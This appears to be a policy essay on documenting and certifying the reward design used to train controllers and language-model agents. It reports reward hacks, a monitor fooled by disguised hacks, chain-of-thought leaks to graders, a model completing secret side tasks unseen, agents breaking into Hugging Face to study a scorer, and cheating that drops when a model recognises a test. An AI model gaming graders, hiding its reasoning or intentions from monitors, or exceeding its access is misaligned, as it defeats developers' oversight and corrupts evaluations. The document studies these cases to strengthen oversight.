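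An option study has no entry for a learned controller's horizon, which is how far ahead consequences counted during training. The 25 years in HSE's example are the period over which the analyst counts accidents. An operator could analyse the pump's risks over its whole life and still not notice that its controller had learned to ignore anything more than half an hour ahead. The Federal Reserve's look-ahead entry is a better model for this part of the record because it includes the chosen horizon, a longer and a shorter alternative, and the reasons for rejecting both.

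A horizon field for a learned policy should contain the settings that determine the horizon and, from the hazard analysis, the longest delay between an action and the harm it can cause. A reader could then compare the horizon with that delay.

| Controller | Horizon, by the 1/(1 − γ) rule | Longest delay before harm |
|---|---|---|
| Pump, γ = 0.9, one-minute steps | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Pump, γ = 0.99, one-minute steps | 100 minutes | 30 minutes |
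| Pump, γ = 0.99, ten-second steps | About 17 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Flight controller, γ = 0.99, 20 steps a second | 5 seconds | 30 seconds |

A policy with a horizon shorter than the delay can still be safe if the penalty is large enough to offset the discount. With a 30-minute delay, the pump needed a horizon of about 37 minutes before gentle running became the better policy, so a horizon longer than the delay does not guarantee safety. The certifier would have to calculate the returns in both cases, but a mismatch between horizon and delay in the table would be a good reason to start there.

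## Training rewards of agents built on language models

The file would be far longer for a software agent than for the pump, because developers train one policy on many tasks with different scoring rules. Such an agent is a language model that works on a task by writing text and using software tools, such as a code editor or a web browser. The policy is the model, which maps everything it has read and written so far to the next piece of text. Developers first teach it to predict text and then train it by reinforcement learning in many environments. Each environment consists of tasks, the software the model may use, and a grader, the program that calculates the reward.

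### A grader for every task

In the practitioner's handbook *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) distinguishes rewards that a program calculates from rewards that a learned judge gives. A program might run unit tests (small automatic checks on code) or compare an answer with the correct one. A learned judge is a second model trained to predict what people prefer. Developers also shape training with written principles that are not a formula, such as the constitution Anthropic publishes for its Claude models.

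In research on monitoring agents, OpenAI gave an agent an unfinished codebase and told it to make all the unit tests pass. The reward could be as simple as 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise. A certifier would learn almost nothing from that formula, because the tests determine what counts as success. During training, the agent found two reward hacks that affected nearly all the environments. A certifier who closely examined only a few of those environments would have had a good chance of finding both.

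If environment i supplies a share wᵢ of the training episodes, and the policy earns an average reward of Rᵢ there, the developers are roughly maximising

J = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + w₃R₃ + …

The shares therefore act as weights, and a certifier needs them as much as the graders. The training algorithm can also change how much a reward counts. GRPO, an algorithm that Verma uses, has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the attempts. It reinforces or discourages each attempt according to

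A = (r − m)/s,

where r is the attempt's reward, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Suppose eight attempts are equally good, except that one deletes a user's files. With a penalty of 1 for deleting files, A for that attempt is about −2.6. With a penalty of 100 it is still about −2.6, because m and s grow along with the penalty. If all eight attempts delete the files, r equals m every time and the policy learns nothing from the penalty. The size of a penalty matters when attempts also differ in other ways, and some variants of GRPO don't divide by s, so the record has to include this step.

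The horizon depends largely on how much text and how many tool calls the developers allow before an episode ends, and on when the grader runs. An agent that leaves a security hole in a program loses no reward if the grader only checks that the program works today. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses a model named Claude Mythos Preview, raises the concern that rewarding planning over long horizons could in theory lead a model to seek power, even if every outcome rewarded in training was harmless.

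### What the record would contain

| Part of the record | Contents | What a certifier could check |
|---|---|---|
| Environments | Tasks, share of episodes, dates of use | Which behaviour received the most training |
| Graders | Code, or the judge model with its instructions | Whether a wrong or harmful solution scores well |
| Grader inputs | The exact text each grader received | Whether it saw anything it should not have |
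| Combination of scores | Scaling, clipping, weights, algorithm | Whether a penalty has the intended effect |
| Horizon | Limits on text, tool calls and time; treatment of unfinished tasks | Whether later harm can lower the reward |
| Changes | Environments repaired, added or dropped, with reasons | Which faults earlier versions had |

The developers have to keep the judge model itself, because nobody can reconstruct its scores from a description. They should also store a separate score for each part of the reward. In one of Verma's training runs, the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. With separate scores, a reader could look for the part that was rising. Verma devotes chapters to logging rewards and to run manifests, which record the settings for each training run, so even someone with one or a few graphics processors can keep such files.

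### What Anthropic discloses about its environments

Before training Mythos Preview, Anthropic checked the training environments for potential reward hacks and for rewards that did not match the instructions. It found and fixed numerous faults but missed others, and it has not measured how effective the check is. In a separate check, Anthropic looked for environments that reward pursuing broad real-world goals, or in which gaining power or resources would help the model score well. No environment received a high rating, and staff who reviewed the highest-rated ones found nothing concerning.

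thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on a later report by the company, describes a similar check in which Claude Mythos rates all the environments. thezvi objects that the rating assumes the model will solve each task in the intended way. If a task is impossible because a file is missing, for example, the grader may end up rewarding quite different behaviour from what its description suggests.

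Anthropic also monitors training episodes for reward hacking. In a test on realistic examples, a key part of this monitoring flagged about 90 per cent of the hacks often enough for them to count as a severe problem. In some of the missed hacks, the model did only the part of a task that would be graded. In another, it stated a wrong answer so confidently that a judge model accepted it. These hacks look like ordinary work or mistakes in a transcript, so a reader needs to know what the grader checks to recognise them.

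The monitor was less reliable at catching deliberately disguised hacks. Anthropic had Mythos Preview rewrite some of the detected hacks in up to ten rounds, with access to the monitor's reasoning, and the monitor then failed to classify about 40 per cent of them as severe. Anthropic considers this test unrealistically hard because the monitor's verdicts are not part of the reward, so the model has no incentive in training to evade it. An outsider could verify that the reward excludes these verdicts only by examining the reward code.

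The clearest entry on a design decision describes environments that Anthropic added after its staff began using an early version of the model. These penalise behaviour such as gaining unauthorised access, cleaning up destructively and going well beyond the task. They reward the model only for avoiding this behaviour, not for completing the task, because rewarding completion could have taught it to misbehave covertly. Anthropic also designed them to differ from its evaluations so that the evaluations would remain a fair test.

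A certifier who checked this reasoning against the graders would notice that they may also reward inaction. An agent that does nothing avoids all the forbidden behaviour and would presumably score full marks, like the parked car in the tests by Knox and colleagues. The certifier should therefore ask how often the model gives up on similar tasks that it could complete safely.

Anthropic also discloses that it chose not to address some known problems, including whistleblowing by the model, because it had not investigated their causes well enough to design a principled remedy.

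The account of training contains no grader code, reward formulas or figures for each environment's share of training, and Anthropic removed some passages to protect its intellectual property. Its technical staff can read the full text, and the company planned to show that text to some external reviewers. For an earlier pilot report, Anthropic (2025) gave the removed passages to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and asked whether removing them was appropriate. A developer could similarly let a certifier read the graders without publishing them.

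### Graders that read the reasoning

A model often writes out its reasoning, called its chain of thought, before it answers. Developers read this text for signs that the model intends to misbehave. If a grader can also see the text, the model may learn to write reasoning that scores well, which would make the text weaker evidence of what the model is doing. Developers therefore try to hide the chain of thought from graders.

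At Anthropic, a technical error gave the reward code access to the model's chain of thought in about 8 per cent of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The error affected environments for office work, the use of graphical computer interfaces and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. It also affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic does not know how much the error changed the way Mythos Preview reasons. In a test of secret side tasks, Mythos Preview succeeded without revealing the side task in a long chain of thought 3.8 per cent of the time, compared with about zero for previous models. The error may have contributed to this increase, but Mythos Preview is also much more capable than its predecessors.

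Redwood Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI, lists two other cases at Anthropic in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. In one, a separate error exposed less than 0.01 per cent of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. The other affected Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic had not clearly decided whether to avoid such exposure.

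The problem continued in later models. Anthropic published its next Risk Report on 14 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Webull, a brokerage that also carries news, reports that Anthropic estimated a leak in at least 2.7 per cent of episodes for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. New controls are meant to bring the rate below 0.1 per cent.

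Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes similar errors at OpenAI. Some of the model judges used to train recent models had received the chain of thought. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected judge scored 1.5 per cent of episodes. OpenAI discovered the errors after building a program to detect such leaks and running it on records of past training.

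Outsiders could not have learned this from the models' answers. In its earlier post on Anthropic, Redwood had praised OpenAI for apparently keeping the chain of thought out of training. It based that judgment on how openly OpenAI's models described their intention to misbehave, and on what it had heard about the company's efforts. Redwood's specialists were looking for this fault, yet they wrongly credited OpenAI with avoiding it.

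A developer's own description of its policy isn't enough either. In December, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to the Opus 4.5 system card, which describes the model and its tests, to clarify that it had continued its practice of not training on the chain of thought. Opus 4 had already been an exception to that practice, and Opus 4.6 became another. The paragraph may well be true of Opus 4.5, but confirming it would require the inputs that the graders received.

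### How many episodes to inspect

Redwood estimates that inspecting 100 random samples of the exact text sent to Anthropic's graders would probably have revealed the 8 per cent error, if the inspector knew what to look for. The arithmetic supports this. If a share p of episodes is affected, the chance of finding at least one among n random samples is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Case | Share of episodes affected | Chance of finding it in 100 samples | Samples for a 95% chance |
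|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% or more | At least 94% | 110 or fewer |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 78% | 199 |
| Upper limit of Anthropic's new target | 0.1% | 10% | About 3,000 |
| Earlier error in Opus 4.6 | Less than 0.01% | Less than 1% | More than 30,000 |

The calculation assumes that the samples come from the whole training run. An error confined to the last few days would be easy to miss in samples from the first month. Redwood suggests focusing some of the inspection on especially influential parts of training, such as the end.

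For rare errors, a certifier would need software that searches every stored input. Redwood also proposes a test that doesn't require reading the inputs, in which the tester alters only the chain of thought in a random set of episodes, runs the grader again and checks whether the reward changes. Judge models can give slightly different scores to the same text, so the tester has to measure that variation first. Redwood, an outsider that has not seen the software, guesses that noticing the error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 would have taken one person a few hours, and that a fairly reliable process for preventing it would have taken a couple of person-weeks.

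### What a reviewer of OpenAI's evidence could not check

OpenAI argued that its leak had probably done little harm. Access to the chain of thought had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and a measure of how well the models' reasoning reveals their behaviour stayed fairly constant over the affected training. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant, though not GPT-5.4 Thinking, and saw no change in this measure.

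Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed, and judged that the evidence removed about 80 per cent of the extra concern the leak had raised about deploying these models. The remaining doubt concerns rare events. Suppose a model mentions a wish for power in 0.1 per cent of the episodes that the affected grader scored, and the grader penalises it only in those. The model could learn to stop mentioning the wish without necessarily changing either of OpenAI's measures. Because the affected grader scored 1.5 per cent of all episodes, the penalised ones would make up about one in 67,000 of the total. The review gives a share ten times as large, evidently by mistake.

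Even one in 67,000 episodes could be a lot of training. The reviewer guesses that the whole run might have contained ten trillion tokens (words or parts of words), of which about 150 million would have been in the affected episodes. OpenAI knows the true size of the run but treats it as commercially sensitive, and the reviewer calls it the most important fact missing from the company's account. OpenAI did report experiments, nearly all with more affected samples than any of the released models, in which several properties of the reasoning did not change substantially, but it did not test whether a model admits to rare bad intentions.

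Redwood suggests measuring the leak's effect by taking the average difference between the rewards from graders that see the reasoning and graders that do not, then dividing it by the standard deviation of the reward. This would be useful but could miss large effects that are rare. If the score drops from 1 to 0 in one episode out of 1,000, the average falls by only 0.001. A certifier should also ask to read the episodes with the largest differences.

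The reviewer struggled to evaluate key claims in the first draft, and the review led OpenAI to add answers to the most important questions before publication. In some places, however, OpenAI staff still assert that something is fine based on evidence they have not shared. The reviewer found the final version reasonable if readers trust the company, but not at all convincing if they assume it presented its evidence selectively. A certifier would need the withheld evidence, because certification is supposed to be useful even to people who don't trust the developer.

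### Agents that study the scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to The Decoder, OpenAI first reported that the agents did this to steal the test's solutions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), whose investigators worked at OpenAI's premises, reconstructed a different motive. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR found that the agents wanted to understand how the scorer was implemented.

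The scorer was part of a test, so the finding does not show that training rewarded an interest in graders. To find out, an investigator would have to look for training environments in which knowing more about the grader led to a higher score. METR wants companies to log such incidents and investigate how the agents' motives arose from training, preferably with independent researchers in charge.

Testing the finished model may not reveal how training affected it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, cite the CoinRun policy as a model that produces the right output for the wrong reason. An agent trying to score well can be harder to diagnose because it may recognise the test. thezvi describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained an early version of Opus 4.8 to pursue reward. After this training, the model cheated more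 often on impossible coding tasks. When the instructions presented the same tasks as a test for reward hacking, it cheated significantly less. An outsider who ran the tasks only with those instructions could easily have concluded that the training had done little harm.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested how much different kinds of access help auditors. The researchers first taught a language model about supposed errors in the reward models that score such systems, such as giving higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. Then they trained it to exploit some of these errors. The model also exploited others that it had only read about, so it had apparently learned a general aim of pleasing the reward model.

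Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how it had been trained. Three could examine its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included searching the data, prompting the model in unusual ways and analysing its internal activity. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and did not find the objective.

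The result supports giving certifiers more than the finished product, but only four teams took part. The successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so the experiment can't show how much each helped. The training data also contained documents describing the reward model's errors, which made searching it unusually productive. A commercial developer's data may contain no such documents. The nearest equivalent would be the graders themselves, with examples of what they scored highly, but the experiment did not test how much an auditor could learn from those.

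### What outsiders may demand

Annex XI of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document what a model is designed to optimise for, in terms close to those of Annex IV. In principle this covers reward design, but as under Annex IV, one sentence would probably be enough, for example that the model learns to score well with automated graders and to match human preferences. The EU's AI Office and national authorities can request this documentation, but the public cannot. The voluntary Code of Practice for these models includes a standard form for the same information, which a developer can complete without listing every environment or handing over grader code.

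California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, announced in May (OpenAI, 2026), explains how the company's practices align with this law and with the EU code. The framework's processes cover models that the company has deployed externally and, in some cases, models it uses internally, where the risk is that they circumvent oversight. A company can describe how it assesses catastrophic risks without describing its graders. Candidate models that OpenAI trained with a different reward and never deployed would mostly fall outside the framework's scope.

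OpenAI has since called for stricter law, asking for mandatory national rules based on capability and supporting further state legislation in the meantime (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Rules based on capability would probably focus on what a model can do, such as breaking into computer systems. Two models can be equally capable after training on very different rewards, so these rules would need a separate provision on training to cover the graders that assign the rewards.

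A safety case normally supports a decision to deploy, but a developer could also write one before training begins, when the environments and graders exist and a reviewer can still have them changed. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the debate about using safety cases for the most advanced AI systems as nascent.

Recent delays show that developers can make time to review training. In August 2026, OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until it had more evidence of alignment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a pause in some high-risk environments until someone could review them manually. An outside certifier could take part in that review, starting with the environments that supply the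 most episodes and a random sample of the rest.

Thezvi reports that Anthropic also plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development activities and have AI systems search them for problems. These logs could contain most of the record described above, including dropped environments and the inputs to each grader. They are intended for the company's own use, so a certifier would need a contract or a law that grants access to them.
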